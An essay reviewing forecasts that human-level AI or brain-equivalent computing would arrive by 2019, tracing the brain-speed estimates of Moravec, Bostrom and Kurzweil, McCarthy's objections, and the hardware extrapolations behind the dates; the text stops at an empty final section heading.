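# Forecasts of human-level AI by 2019 and the case against them

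## What the forecasts for 2019 predicted

Between 1999 and 2011, several writers and research projects forecast that human-level machine intelligence, or the computing power they thought it would need, would arrive around 2019. The inventor Ray Kurzweil did so in 1999 and the philosopher Nick Bostrom in 2000. In 2009, the neuroscientist Henry Markram promised a computer simulation of the human brain within ten years. By 2011, the developers of OpenCog, an open-source AI project, had scheduled human-level AI for 2019 to 2021.

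Bostrom (2000), in *When Machines Outsmart Humans*, conceded that the history of AI was full of broken promises. He blamed the early failures on the computers of the 1960s and 1970s, which were too slow for the attempts to work and by his reckoning had less processing power than a cockroach. If he was right, faster machines might succeed, and forecasters could measure and project computer speed. Bostrom admitted that he had no equally rigorous way to estimate how long it would take to develop the programs.

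### The terms

Human-level AI is a machine that can do roughly the full range of intellectual work a person can. In an office, for example, it could answer letters, check invoices, summarise a meeting and, like a new employee, soon learn to use a program it had never seen before. A chess program that beats the world champion is not human-level AI, because it can't do this other work. Later authors mostly use the term artificial general intelligence, or AGI, for the same thing.

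Authors define human-level AI somewhat differently. Bostrom writes of the "general-purpose smartness" that people have. Kurzweil relies on the Turing test, in which a judge converses with a machine and a person and tries to tell which is which. In *Response to Mitchell Kapor's essay titled 'Why I think I will win'* he still calls it the right measure of human-level intelligence, if the rules are right. The rules matter because a machine can fool a casual judge for five minutes long before it can fool an expert for two hours.

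Computer speed is commonly measured in operations per second. One MIPS is a million instructions per second. FLOPS counts floating-point operations, meaning arithmetic on numbers with a decimal point, and Kurzweil uses the term "calculations". Older authors treat these units as roughly interchangeable. According to Bostrom, a good personal computer in 2000 ran at about 1,000 MIPS, or a billion instructions per second.

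Forecasters used the same measure for brain-equivalent computing power, the number of operations per second a computer would need to do what a human brain does. They estimated it by counting neurons and their connections, or by comparing a piece of nervous tissue with a program that does a similar job. Bostrom reported typical estimates from 100 million to 100 billion MIPS. Kurzweil's figure of 20 million billion calculations per second equals 20 billion MIPS, towards the upper end of that range.

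Moore's law is the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. That makes five doublings in ten years, so a chip in a new laptop holds about 32 times as many transistors as a chip of the same size in a ten-year-old one. Writers often extend the law to computer speed. Bostrom did this openly, noting that the original observation concerned only the density of transistors on a chip, but that processing power had closely followed.

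Price-performance is the computing speed that a fixed sum of money, usually 1,000 dollars, buys. If 1,000 dollars buys a computer twice as fast as it did two years earlier, price-performance has doubled. The measure distinguishes what a household or a small research group can afford from what a government laboratory can run. Bostrom put the most powerful supercomputer in 2000 at about 10 million MIPS, ten thousand times the speed of a good personal computer.

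### Three different claims

People who discuss these forecasts often run three claims together.

One prediction is that a computer will perform as many operations per second as a human brain. This concerns only speed, so a computer that did nothing but process payroll could fulfill it if it were fast enough.

Another prediction is that somebody will run a detailed model of a brain's neurons and connections on a computer. The modellers will need to know how the neurons behave and which connects to which, and they may need a far faster machine than the usual brain estimates suggest. In his 2009 TEDGlobal talk, *Supercomputing the brain's secrets*, Markram said that his team's model took about one laptop's worth of computing for each neuron, or 10,000 laptops for a small piece of cortex. A human brain has about 86 billion neurons, so a whole brain at that level of detail would take more than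 800 times Bostrom's upper estimate, even with laptops no faster than his personal computer of 2000.

The last claim is that a machine will be able to do the intellectual work that people do, whether or not it works like a brain.

The claims are related. Bostrom thought simulating a brain might be one way to reach human-level ability. He described a proposal to take apart a frozen brain, record every neuron and connection, and run the result on a computer, so the builders would not need to understand thought. He also described using the brain's learning methods to build a system that learns as a toddler does, and then teaching it. Both approaches need a lot of computing. But a forecaster can be right about computing speed and wrong about everything expected to follow from it, and a working brain model could be useful to neuroscientists even if it could never hold a conversation.

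Markram's promise shows how easily the second and third claims can be confused. He presented the model as a way to study the brain, reduce animal experiments and find treatments for mental disorders, which is a simulation claim. He closed by saying that if the project succeeded, it would send a hologram to TED in ten years "to talk to you", which sounds like a claim about ability. In *The Human Brain Project Hasn't Lived Up to Its Promise*, Yong (2019) reports Markram later saying that he had never meant to build an artificial intelligence or beat a Turing test, and had wanted a test bed for scientists' hypotheses. Most of the talk fits that account, so the hologram remark is weak evidence that he forecast human-level AI.

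### The four forecasts

In *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999), Kurzweil wrote a chapter on each of the years 2009, 2019, 2029 and 2099, as if he were reporting from that year. His forecast is first in the table.

| Forecast | Prediction | Year | Kind of claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kurzweil, 1999 | A $4,000 computer matches the human brain at 20 million billion calculations per second | 2019 | Speed |
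| Bostrom, 2000 (published 2003) | The best supercomputer reaches the upper estimate of the brain's speed, 100 billion MIPS | Before 2019 | Speed |
| Markram, 2009 | A detailed computer model of the whole human brain | Within ten years, so by 2019 | Simulation |
| OpenCog, 2011 | "Full-On Human Level AGI" | 2019 to 2021 | Human-level ability |

Only OpenCog's developers predicted human-level AI itself between 2019 and 2021. The two best-known forecasts, Kurzweil's and Bostrom's, predicted that the hardware for it would be ready in that period. Bostrom gave no date for the software. He thought it reasonable to take seriously the possibility that hardware, software and input devices would all be ready within fifty years, by about 2050, but he stressed that nobody could predict the timing rigorously. He was arguing against ruling out human-level AI, which is a much weaker claim than forecasting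 it.

The two speed forecasts also differ by more than the table suggests. Bostrom was forecasting the speed of the world's fastest computer, and he allowed a few extra years for AI researchers to get time on a comparable one. Kurzweil was forecasting the speed of a device that an ordinary buyer could afford. If supercomputers had remained ten thousand times faster than personal computers until 2019, Bostrom's forecast would have put a good personal computer at about 10 million MIPS, some two thousand times slower than the machine Kurzweil expected. Kurzweil priced that machine at $4,000 in the chapter on 2019 but at $1,000 in the summary at the front of the book.

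### What Kurzweil put at 2029

Kurzweil did not forecast human-level AI by 2019, although many later readers credit him with doing so. In the prologue he expected computers to reach the brain's memory capacity and speed by around 2020, but added that this would "not automatically" give them the flexibility of human intelligence. He considered the organisation and content of those resources, which he called the software of intelligence, just as important. He hoped to get that software partly by scanning brains and copying their circuitry, and partly by training large artificial neural networks until they could read and understand documents.

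His chapter on 2019 describes reports of computers passing the Turing test, but informed observers agree that no machine has yet passed a valid one, because the judges were too unsophisticated or the interviews too short. In his chapter on 2029, machines routinely pass versions that appear valid, but people still argue over whether machine intelligence equals human intelligence in all its diversity.

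Kurzweil has kept to the later date, 2029. Mitchell Kapor, a software entrepreneur, bet him that no machine would pass the test by then. In his reply to Kapor, Kurzweil says that he specified 2029 in the 1999 book, and that in 1989 he had predicted only that it would happen in the first half of the century. AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near*, a summary of his 2005 book, quotes him as expecting computers to pass by the end of the 2020s. He gave 2029 again in IEEE Spectrum's *Human-Level AI Is Right Around the Corner—or Hundreds of Years Away*.

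Some websites still attribute Kurzweil's predictions for 2029 to 2019. AGIRecord's *Ray Kurzweil*, an entry on a website that tracks AGI predictions, lists 2019 as his predicted arrival date and marks the forecast as failed. As evidence, it gives a quotation that joins two passages with an ellipsis. The passage about a $1,000 device matching the brain does come from his summary of 2019, but the one about computers routinely passing the Turing test describes 2029. The entry also counts it against him that no machines claimed to be conscious in 2019, which is another prediction from his 2029 chapter. A reviewer on the website Prometheus Root also misdates the Turing test prediction to 2019.

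Garbled versions of Kurzweil's figures appeared as soon as his book did. *'Human' machines*, published in The Christian Science Monitor in March 1999, put the brain's processing power at 20 billion calculations per second. Kurzweil's figure was 20 million billion, a million times higher. By the lower figure, a brain would be only about twenty times as fast as a good personal computer from 2000.

Kurzweil and his publisher share some of the blame. The jacket text announced that machines would exceed the brain's memory and computing ability by 2020, "with human attributes not far behind", and few readers would guess that he meant another decade. Kurzweil also predicted capable software for 2019. In his forecast, simulated teachers handle most learning, reliable robots clean the house, automated systems drive the cars, and most business transactions involve an artificial character with a good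 command of spoken language. He wrote that people in 2019 would find the remaining advantages of human intelligence hard to put into words. The table's label for his forecast, speed, correctly describes what he thought would match the brain in 2019, but he also expected programs to do a great deal by then, though not at human level.

### The dispute

In *The Singularity*, a talk for the online magazine Edge, Kurzweil said that many observers accepted his predicted date for the hardware, then about twenty years away, but disputed his claims about the software. He granted that without the software, one has only "an extremely fast calculator". But he argued that knowledge of the brain was also growing exponentially, and he expected machine intelligence comparable to human intelligence within thirty years.

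Forecasters who extrapolated computer speed believed they could use its steady growth to predict when hardware would match the brain. They expected the programs for human-level AI to follow once researchers had such machines, within about ten years in Kurzweil's view. Critics replied that finding those programs, or methods by which a machine could learn them, was harder than building the hardware, and that nobody could predict when it would happen from trends in computer speed.

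## 1974 to 1998: estimating the computing power of the brain

Forecasters could look up the speed of a computer, but they had to estimate the speed of the brain. Bostrom and others adopted the estimate of Hans Moravec, a roboticist who started at Stanford University and later worked at Carnegie Mellon.

Moravec came to the question in the 1970s while writing a program to steer a vehicle around obstacles with a television camera. Moravec (1976) explained in *Today's Computers, Intelligent Machines and Our Future* that the computer needed several minutes for each picture, so testing a change to the program could take hours. Some promising ideas needed ten or a hundred times as much computing, and he could not reasonably try them. He concluded that the machines were between a hundred thousand and a million times too slow to match human nervous systems at tasks such as seeing.

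### The first estimates

Moravec (1976), in *The Role of Raw Power in Intelligence*, estimated that gap in two ways, one of them based on vision. The optic nerve has a million fibres, so he treated what the eye sees as a picture of a million points, renewed ten times a second. He took the visual part of the brain to be a thousand times as thick as the layer of neurons that performs one simple operation on a picture, such as picking out edges. Human vision would then perform 10,000 such operations a second, each on a whole picture. The PDP-10, the standard computer in AI laboratories, took 160 seconds to perform one, which made it 1.6 million times too slow. Moravec reduced this figure to 100,000 because a program need not apply every operation to every part of every picture.

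Moravec's other method was to count neurons. He assumed that the brain has 40 billion, each either firing or not and able to switch once a millisecond, which comes to 40 trillion bits per second. He rated the PDP-10 at about 8.5 million bits per second. The ratio is nearly five million, but Moravec was using round numbers and called it about a million. Since a PDP-10 ran at roughly 1 MIPS, a millionfold gap puts the brain at about a trillion (10¹²) operations per second.

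He thought engineers could close the gap in ten years. A thousand dollars already bought a machine only somewhat weaker than a PDP-10, and he expected the cost of computing to fall a hundredfold in five years and another tenfold in the five after that. At that rate, a million dollars would buy the equivalent of a million such machines by about 1986.

Moravec (2004), in *Robot Predictions Evolution*, dates his first write-up to 1974 and gives the same 10¹² operations per second and the same ten-year timescale as the 1976 essay. But he recalls proposing an effort on the scale of the Apollo Moon programme, costing a few billion dollars, to connect a million microprocessors. In the 1976 essay he asked for less than a thousandth of that money, so he may have been recalling an earlier draft. In both versions, the hardware would be ready in the mid-1980s.

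### From the retina to the brain

In the mid-1980s Moravec reworked the estimate for a book. Instead of counting switches, he took a piece of nervous tissue whose job researchers understood, the retina, and looked up what a computer needs to do the same job. He gave the calculation its best-known form a decade later. Moravec (1998), in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, proceeds as follows:

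1. The retina detects edges and movement. Each of the million fibres leaving it reports on one patch of the image, so one image requires a million detections.
2. A robot vision program needs about 100 instructions for one such detection, and therefore 100 million instructions for an image.
3. The retina handles about ten images a second, so a computer needs a billion instructions per second, or 1,000 MIPS, to keep up with it.
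4. The brain, at 1,500 cubic centimetres, is about 100,000 times as large as the retina. Multiplying by that ratio gives 100 million MIPS, or 10¹⁴ operations per second.

The figure for the retina is a round number, but it is based on a comparison with existing edge-detection programs, whose instructions can be counted. Moravec (2000), in *Robots, Re-Evolving Mind*, allows "a few hundred" instructions for each detection and gives a total of over 1,000 MIPS.

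The last step is much less certain, and Moravec called it "a risky extrapolation". Even the ratio of sizes is imprecise. He describes the retina as less than a centimetre square and half a millimetre thick. A full square centimetre of that thickness would fit into the brain 30,000 times, so his ratio of 100,000 requires a patch about a third as large.

A bigger uncertainty is whether to scale from the retina to the brain by volume. In the 1980s Moravec scaled by number of neurons and estimated that the brain performs 10 trillion operations per second, ten thousand times his figure for the retina. The neuron counts in his 1998 paper, 100 million for the retina and 100 billion for the brain, give a ratio of only one thousand, which puts the brain at 1 trillion operations per second. The choice between neurons and volume can therefore change the estimate a hundredfold.

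The journal that published the 1998 paper also printed *Peer Commentary on Moravec's Paper*, which opens with Hanson (1998). In it, the computer scientist Anders Sandberg objected to comparing the volumes of the retina and the brain, because the tissues differ in structure. He estimated that the brain has only 1,000 to 10,000 times as many neurons as the retina and concluded that Moravec's estimate might be too small. This was backwards, since a smaller ratio would make Moravec's estimate too large. But Sandberg also suspected that the cortex, a dense three-dimensional network, does more computing than the flat retina, which would raise the estimate.

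Moravec gave an evolutionary argument for basing his estimate on brain volume rather than neuron count. Two small neurons use about as much of an animal's resources as one neuron of twice the size, so he expected evolution to maximize the computing done by each unit of tissue, however many cells it contained. He admitted that the retina is not typical brain tissue and that his estimate could therefore be too high or too low. Evolution may have packed more computing into the retina than into ordinary brain tissue, because vision is so important and the retina has to be so thin and transparent. Or the rest of the brain may have evolved better designs because it doesn't need to be transparent.

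One advantage of Moravec's method is that it starts from the output of the whole retina, so the estimate already includes whatever goes on inside the retina's cells. Moravec made this point in reply to another commentator, Paul Hughes, who complained that he was ignoring microtubules, tiny structures inside neurons that some people think take part in computing.

Moravec's estimate of 100 million MIPS is for a machine that does what a brain does, not necessarily by simulating neurons. Divided among 100 billion neurons, it allows 1,000 instructions per second for each. Moravec noted that this is probably too few to simulate a real neuron, which can produce 1,000 precisely timed pulses per second. He was assuming very efficient programs that reproduce the combined effect of about a thousand neurons at a time. Nobody had such programs for most of the brain, so in estimating the hardware he was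 also assuming considerable progress in software.

### Counting neurons, connections and signals

The alternative is to count everything that happens in the brain, with no attempt to find out what it is for. Bostrom (1998), in *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, multiplies four numbers:

| Factor | Value | What Bostrom has to assume |
|---|---|---|
| Neurons in the brain | 100 billion | All of them contribute to intelligence |
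| Connections (synapses) per neuron | 5,000 | An average holds across very different kinds of neuron |
| Signals per second along each connection | 100 | Connections are this busy all the time |
| Bits in each signal | 5 | A computer spends one operation on each bit |

The product is 2.5 × 10¹⁷ operations per second, which Bostrom rounded to 10¹⁷. He regarded this as close to an upper limit, because large groups of neurons often have to fire together to be detected above the noise, so many of the signals repeat one another, and a program could skip the repetition. His main reason for thinking the figure might be too low was that tracking signals to the nearest millisecond, instead of the nearest ten milliseconds, would multiply the total by ten. He left out this factor because he thought his other values were already too high.

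The result depends heavily on what one counts. In his comment on Moravec, Sandberg counted signals between small columns of about 100 neurons. He assumed 100 million columns, each connected to 1 percent of the others, with 100 signals a second on every link. At one instruction per signal, that comes to 10¹⁶ operations per second, a tenth of Bostrom's figure and a hundred times Moravec's. Moravec did not think any such count measured computing, because only the result mattered to him and a brain might use a great many signals to get a simple one.

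Bostrom used both methods, taking Moravec's 10¹⁴ as his lower limit and 10¹⁷ as his upper one. He thought that, if anything, the cortex would be more redundant than the retina, because there is more evolutionary pressure to streamline basic tasks like finding edges. If so, Moravec's figure would be too high. In a 2005 postscript, he added that researchers who had simulated the early stages of hearing also arrived at about 10¹⁴. This result supports Moravec's figure, but it comes from another sensory system, so it doesn't show whether the parts of the brain that plan and reason are similar.

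Bostrom repeated these limits in his 2000 essay. A thousandfold range is tolerable for a forecaster because computers would become a thousand times faster in ten years if their speed doubled every year, or in fifteen if it doubled every eighteen months.

### How Moravec's date moved

In his 2004 account, Moravec lists his successive expectations:

| Period | Brain's operations per second | Machine | Date |
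|---|---|---|---|
| 1974 | 10¹² | A million linked microprocessors, for a few billion dollars | About ten years later |
| End of the 1970s | No new figure | A supercomputer, given the effort that weapons laboratories received | About 20 years later |
| Mid-1980s | 10¹³ | A $10,000 computer | 2020 or 2030 |
| Mid-1990s | 10¹⁴ | A $1,000 personal computer | About 2030 |

Moravec's predicted date moved back by more than forty years, from about 1984 to about 2030. His larger estimate of the brain's computing power explains only part of the delay. A hundredfold increase adds less than seven years if computers double in speed every year, and about thirteen if they double every two years. Most of the delay came from a change in his assumption about who would pay. He first imagined a government paying for a crash programme, but later based his date on when ordinary buyers could afford the machine.

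The change between the last two rows is more favourable to him. He raised his estimate of the brain's speed tenfold and cut the assumed price of the computer tenfold. Together these changes required a hundred times more computing power per dollar, but the date hardly moved. He explained that the price of computing had fallen faster in the 1990s than he had expected.

Moravec's dates for capable robots roughly matched his dates for the hardware. In *The Universal Robot* (1991), he still used the figure of 10 trillion, which he described as equal to ten thousand Cray-2 supercomputers. He thought hardware would match even the well-developed parts of human intelligence in less than fifty years, and he expected robots that could reason between 2030 and 2040. These would come after generations that could only follow a program, learn from reward and punishment, or rehearse a task in simulation.

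In his 1998 paper, Moravec predicted that cheap machines would have the required power "in the 2020s" and home computers would have it before 2030, slightly earlier than the "by about 2030" he gave in his 2004 summary. The difference is well within the error of the method. Moravec put the power available to an individual AI program in 1998 at 500 MIPS. This would reach 100 million MIPS in about 2016 if it doubled every year, about 2024 if it doubled every eighteen months, and about 2033 if it doubled every two years.

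He also gave an earlier date in April 1998, when he told one of his commentators that he was content to work patiently "towards AI around 2020". A few weeks before, he had sketched a model in which a researcher's workstation, costing $100,000 a year with support, starts at 100 MIPS and doubles in power every year, reaching 100 million MIPS in year 20. A laboratory with that budget would have this much power years before a household did, which probably explains why he could name 2020 for AI and the 2020s for cheap hardware.

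Moravec expected supercomputers to have more than enough power to match the brain even sooner, within a decade. The largest ones in 1998 ran at a few million MIPS. But he doubted that anyone would use a $20 million machine to do the work of one person. He argued that humanlike machines would make economic sense when their "brains" cost about $1,000, so he based his date on that price.

### Deep Blue and thirty years at 1 MIPS

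In May 1997 IBM's chess computer Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, and Moravec used the match to check his estimate that the brain's computing power is about 100 million MIPS. Deep Blue examined 200 million positions a second. Chess programs on ordinary computers spend about 16,000 instructions on each position, so an ordinary computer would need about 3 million MIPS to match that speed, a thirtieth of Moravec's estimate for the brain. Moravec thought it plausible that Kasparov, perhaps the best player ever, could apply a thirtieth of his brain's power to chess, and concluded that the near-equality of the two players supported the estimate.

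This is weak support, because Moravec had no separate measurement of how much of Kasparov's brain chess was using. If the brain runs at Bostrom's 10¹⁷ operations per second, the share falls to about one part in thirty thousand. That is no harder to believe than the share Moravec inferred, especially as he had argued that people are poorly equipped for rational thought because it evolved recently. At most, the match is evidence against estimates well below 3 million MIPS.

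Moravec made better use of chess in a longer argument about why AI had disappointed. He wrote that computers in general became 100,000 times more powerful between 1960 and 1990, but the power available to an AI program stayed at about 1 MIPS, which he compared to the brain of an insect. Researchers had used the gains to buy cheaper machines. According to *Power and Presence* (Moravec, 1998), AI laboratories used $10 million supercomputers in the mid-1960s, $1 million machines in the 1970s, $100,000 minicomputers in the early 1980s and $10,000 workstations by the late 1980s. Funding shrank and the number of researchers grew, so each researcher ended up with about as much computing power as before.

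After 1990 the prices levelled off and the power began to rise, to 30 MIPS by 1994 and 500 by 1998. In those years programs learned to read print and recognise speech, and robot vehicles drove across the country. In 1996 a theorem-proving program running for five weeks on a 50-MIPS computer settled a conjecture in algebra that mathematicians had failed to settle for sixty years. Chess programs, unlike the others, had also been improving before 1990, but they had more computing power because computer companies had lent chess programmers their fastest machines throughout.

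The economist Robin Hanson raised two objections in his commentary. He argued that if progress depended on the power of each researcher's computer, a government could speed it up by dismissing most researchers and buying supercomputers for the rest, and he asked whether Moravec would recommend that. Hanson also thought Moravec's examples were selective. He said many AI researchers had avoided chess, vision, speech and handwriting because these fields seemed to need so much computing. Those researchers had chosen problems they thought were limited by a lack of knowledge, and faster machines might help them little.

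On access, Moravec answered that some laboratories did receive an unusually powerful computer, the Connection Machine, which had 4,096 small processors. But when he tried half a dozen ways of running his robot program on one in 1992, he never got more than about 40 MIPS, and his desktop computer already gave him 20. On knowledge, he said that AI's founders had made "a giant mistake" in copying only the conscious surface of thought. He believed that most human intelligence was unconscious and needed both enormous speed and vast stores of knowledge.

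In Moravec's model, a thousand researchers with ordinary workstations have the hardware for human-level AI in year 20, while ten researchers with a 10-million-dollar machine each have it in year 14. But Moravec did not believe that ten people could get through enough trial and error by then. He said information technology had advanced because hundreds of thousands of workers had each contributed something, often by luck. He was conceding that people have to search for the right programs, and that this takes time even once they have the hardware. Moravec had no way to measure how long the search would take, but he expected it to keep up with the hardware.

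### McCarthy's answer

John McCarthy, a founder of AI research and Moravec's adviser at Stanford, had disagreed from the start. He thought existing computers were fast enough and that the field lacked ideas. As Moravec remembers it, McCarthy used to joke that human-level AI would take two Newtons and three Einsteins.

McCarthy disagreed with Moravec in *Comments on "The Role of Raw Power in Intelligence" by Hans Moravec* (1976). He saw no guarantee that the AI ideas of the time would produce human-level intelligence even on a computer a billion times as powerful, a thousand times the increase Moravec was asking for. He also thought the computers of 1976 could reach human-level intelligence, and perhaps human-level vision, if they were programmed well enough.

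Moravec had written that researchers already knew "brute force" solutions to most AI problems and lacked only the machines to run them. McCarthy called this false and argued from Moravec's own figures, which implied that a PDP-10 could apply all thousand layers of visual processing to one picture in 160,000 seconds, or less than two days. Moravec had already used several times that much computer time, so if he knew how to make a computer see, he could have shown it by processing a single picture slowly.

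This refutes the claim that the solutions were known, but not Moravec's better argument that researchers with fast machines can try many methods and keep the ones that work. A researcher who waits two days for each picture can process fewer than 200 a year. Some methods can't be used at that speed. Moravec's 1998 paper describes a speech recogniser called Sphinx II that learned its words from hundreds of hours of recordings, and nobody could have developed it that way on a machine that took days to process a sentence. McCarthy partly agreed, allowing that the shortest path to AI "may well include the million-fold increase" that Moravec wanted.

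The two men drew opposite conclusions from Deep Blue's victory. In *AI as Sport* (1997), McCarthy wrote that the machine needed many millions of times as much computing as a human player, and he took this as a measure of how little researchers understood about intelligence. People ignore most of the possible moves, reject a move because a similar one failed in a similar position, and divide the board into regions that they analyse separately. Programmers had dropped or never mastered these techniques because raw speed won tournaments. McCarthy wanted tournaments with strict limits on computing, so that programmers would have to rediscover the techniques. He noted that brute force failed in Go, which has up to 361 possible moves in a position compared with about 40 in chess, and that Go programs were still weak.

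Moravec's and McCarthy's interpretations depend on how much computing they thought Kasparov's brain was doing. Moravec credited him with the equivalent of 3 million MIPS, most of it unconscious. McCarthy's comparison makes sense only if the brain does far less computing than that when it plays chess, and neither man offered a measurement.

In *What Is Artificial Intelligence?*, McCarthy (2007) repeated that the computers of thirty years earlier were fast enough "if only we knew how to program them". Nobody has written such a program, but his claim is hard to test because he could always answer that the ideas were still missing. Moravec's claim is easier to test, and the 1990s supported it in the fields he cited, where abilities that had hardly advanced in thirty years improved quickly once researchers had faster machines.

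McCarthy had the stronger case on dates, though. He reported that most AI researchers thought new fundamental ideas were necessary, and concluded that nobody could predict when human-level intelligence would arrive. Even if Moravec was right that slow computers had held AI back, his calculation gives only the year in which that obstacle disappears, and others might remain.

### Bostrom's dates

Bostrom agreed with Moravec about the past and tried to supply the missing date for the software. His 1998 paper argues that superintelligence, an intellect much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field, will exist within the first third of the 21st century, or by about 2033.

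Bostrom started from the fastest supercomputer of December 1997, which ran at 1.5 × 10¹² operations per second, and assumed that the top speed would double every twelve or eighteen months. The best machines would then reach his lower limit for the brain between 2004 and 2008 and his upper limit between 2015 and 2024. Simple doubling gives slightly earlier dates for the upper limit, about 2014 and 2022. AI researchers might have to wait up to ten more years for access to such a machine. Bostrom also warned that Moore's law probably had little predictive power beyond the next fifteen years, or about 2012, and all his dates for the upper limit fall after that.

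Bostrom proposed to create the software by copying the way the brain learns. Builders would need the brain's learning rules, a suitable initial structure and plenty of sensory input, which cameras and microphones could supply. He expected the initial structure to be fairly simple because the cortex is so adaptable. When experimenters rerouted visual signals into the hearing area of newborn ferrets' brains, that area became sensitive to visual features, and people blind from an early age use their visual cortex to read Braille. If the cortex can adapt this much, its abilities can't depend much on detailed wiring set by genes. Bostrom thought neuroscientists might know enough about the learning rules and initial structure in about fifteen years, by 2012. He called this "a wild guess", and it is by far the weakest estimate in the paper because it isn't based on a trend.

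He expected the last step, from human-level AI to superintelligence, to be short. Even without better software, an AI running on hardware that doubled in speed every eighteen months would soon think much faster than a person. AIs could also help build better AIs, and could copy skills from one another without repeating the training.

Bostrom added four postscripts over the next ten years. In 1998 and 2000 he reported that supercomputers were on or ahead of schedule. In 2005 he noted that IBM's Blue Gene/L had reached 2.6 × 10¹⁴ operations per second, well above Moravec's estimate and within the years Bostrom had forecast. He also noted that general AI had seen no dramatic breakthrough, although computers had passed the lower limit. This did not contradict his forecast, because he had allowed time for researchers to get access to such machines and for neuroscience to advance.

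In the same postscript, Bostrom considered Blue Brain, Markram's project to simulate brain tissue in detail. He calculated that simulating a whole brain at that level of detail would need about 2 × 10¹⁹ operations per second, two hundred times his upper limit. Blue Brain planned to use 22.8 × 10¹² operations per second for 10,000 neurons. At that rate, the 100 billion neurons he assumed elsewhere would need ten times the figure he calculated.

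In March 2008 Bostrom clarified that he had outlined "the case for" superintelligence by 2033 without denying that someone could outline a case against it. All things considered, he gave superintelligence by that date a probability of less than 50 percent.

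## 1995 to 2003: extrapolating computer speed to 2019

A forecaster who has an estimate of the brain's speed needs two more numbers to get a date: the speed of today's computers and the time they take to double it. The calculation is

years to wait = T × log₂(B ÷ S)

where B is the brain's speed, S is the computer's speed and T is the doubling time in years. The logarithm counts the doublings needed to close the gap, about ten for a thousandfold gap. Kurzweil and Bostrom both extrapolated in this way. They used different brain estimates and different kinds of computer, and both arrived at about 2019.

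### Kurzweil's first dates

Kurzweil estimated the brain's computing speed by multiplying 100 billion neurons by 1,000 connections each and by 200 calculations per second in each connection, which gives 2 × 10¹⁶, or 20 million billion, calculations per second. Bostrom's similar estimate in 1998 was about twelve times higher, mainly because he assumed five times as many connections. Kurzweil did not change his estimate from 1992 to 2001, so every change in his predicted dates over those years came from his assumptions about computers.

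In his magazine column *The Paradigms and Paradoxes of Intelligence*, Kurzweil (1992) started from the Ricoh RN100, a specialised computer whose circuits simulated neurons directly. It performed 128 million connection calculations per second, and his figure for the brain was about 150 million times higher. He took Moore's law to mean that the number of computing elements on a chip and the speed of each element both double every 18 months. The power of a computer whose elements all work at once would therefore quadruple every 18 months and grow a thousandfold in seven and a half years. At that rate, a personal neural computer would match the brain's speed in about 2012. Memory capacity grows only with the number of elements, so he expected it to match the brain's later, in 2019.

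Kurzweil moved his date for computers matching the brain's speed to 2020 in *Turing's Prophecy* (2001), the text of a talk he gave in June 1995. The talk is written as a history told from 2030, by which time he expected computers to reach human levels of intelligence. He did not show how he got 2020. The date was for a "standard personal neural computer", and his figures for ordinary machines would not have supported it. He gave the ordinary personal computer of 2010 a speed of 100,000 MIPS. If that speed doubled every 18 months, it would not reach his estimate of the brain's speed until about 2036.

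### The calculation behind 2019

The calculation for 2019 is in an endnote to *The Age of Spiritual Machines*. Kurzweil started from a 1997 neural computer that cost $2,000 and performed about 2 billion connection calculations per second. He assumed that the speed would double every year. By 2019 it would have doubled 22 times, increasing by a factor of about 4 million, so $2,000 would buy 8 million billion calculations per second and $4,000 would buy 16 million billion. He considered that approximately equal to the brain's 20 million billion.

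He got one doubling a year by adding a second trend to Moore's law. Every two years, the number of transistors on a chip doubles, and because they are closer together, the chip also runs twice as fast, which makes it four times as powerful. In 1992 he had assumed faster growth, equivalent to a doubling every nine months. If he had applied the slower rate to the Ricoh machine, he would have got a date of about 2019 or 2020 instead of 2012.

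The book gives two prices for this machine, $4,000 and $1,000, and Kurzweil's calculation in the endnote supports the $4,000 price. By that calculation, $1,000 buys just over a fifth of the brain figure in 2019 and does not buy all of it until a little over two years later, in 2021. Kurzweil writes in other notes that a $1,000 machine will match the brain by around 2020.

Kurzweil calculated a later date for an ordinary personal computer. Another endnote starts with a 1998 machine that performs 150 million calculations per second. Doubling that speed 27 times gives 20 million billion calculations per second in 2025. Even that date is too early for a conventional design, which, as Kurzweil acknowledged, needs several calculations to simulate a single neural connection.

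### The discount for neural networks

Kurzweil therefore needed the neural computer to get a date as early as 2019. Simulating a connection essentially means repeating a simple calculation: multiply a signal by the connection's strength and add the result to a total. A general-purpose processor takes several instructions to do this and has a lot of circuitry that the calculation doesn't need. Designers can fit many more of these calculations onto a chip that does nothing else. Kurzweil thought they could make the chip even more efficient with analog circuits, which represent numbers as continuously varying quantities such as voltages.

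His estimates of the gain from specialised hardware varied. In 1992 he wrote that specialised machines ran neural networks about a thousand times faster than software on an ordinary personal computer. In the notes to the 1999 book, he projected that $1,000 would buy 4 trillion connection calculations per second in 2009 but only 100 billion ordinary ones, which implies a factor of 40. In *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, Kurzweil (2001) gave a factor of "at least 100", which he said was equivalent to about six years of progress.

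Kurzweil counted connection calculations in the brain, so it is fair to compare the brain with a machine built for them. But a buyer can benefit from the discount only if manufacturers put such circuits into cheap computers and the programs for human-level AI consist mostly of neural-network calculations. Kurzweil's predicted date for hardware therefore depends on an assumption about software. His forecast for 2009 more cautiously assumed that neural-network calculations would make up only a quarter of a computer's work.

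### The law of accelerating returns

Kurzweil expected Moore's law to end by 2019, when transistor features would be only a few atoms wide. In the 2001 essay, he argued that computers would keep improving anyway.

For the essay, he plotted the speed per $1,000 of 49 calculators and computers from across the twentieth century. By his account, speed per $1,000 doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years between 1950 and 1966, and every year by 2001. The machines used five successive technologies: electromechanical calculators, telephone relays, vacuum tubes, separate transistors and, last, integrated circuits, the only one that Moore's law describes.

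Kurzweil attributed the acceleration to what he called the law of accelerating returns. Engineers use each generation of computers to design the next, so better computers lead to faster improvement. Success also attracts money, which speeds up the work further. He applied the law to all technology and to biological evolution, and predicted that the 21st century would bring roughly 20,000 years of progress at the 2001 rate.

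Kurzweil argued that computing would keep growing exponentially because a new technology takes over when the old one nears its limit, as had already happened at least four times. He was answering the objection that exponential growth runs out of resources, as when a species reaches a new habitat, like rabbits in Australia, and multiplies until it runs short of food and space. He agreed that every single technology follows an S-curve, growing slowly, then quickly, then levelling off. He expected three-dimensional circuits to come next, perhaps built from carbon nanotubes, which already worked in laboratories.

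The four earlier changes are good evidence that engineers can replace a technology when it reaches its limits, but weaker evidence that the replacement will be ready on time. A gap of five or ten years between technologies would barely show on a graph covering a century, but it would ruin a forecast for a particular year.

### The double exponential

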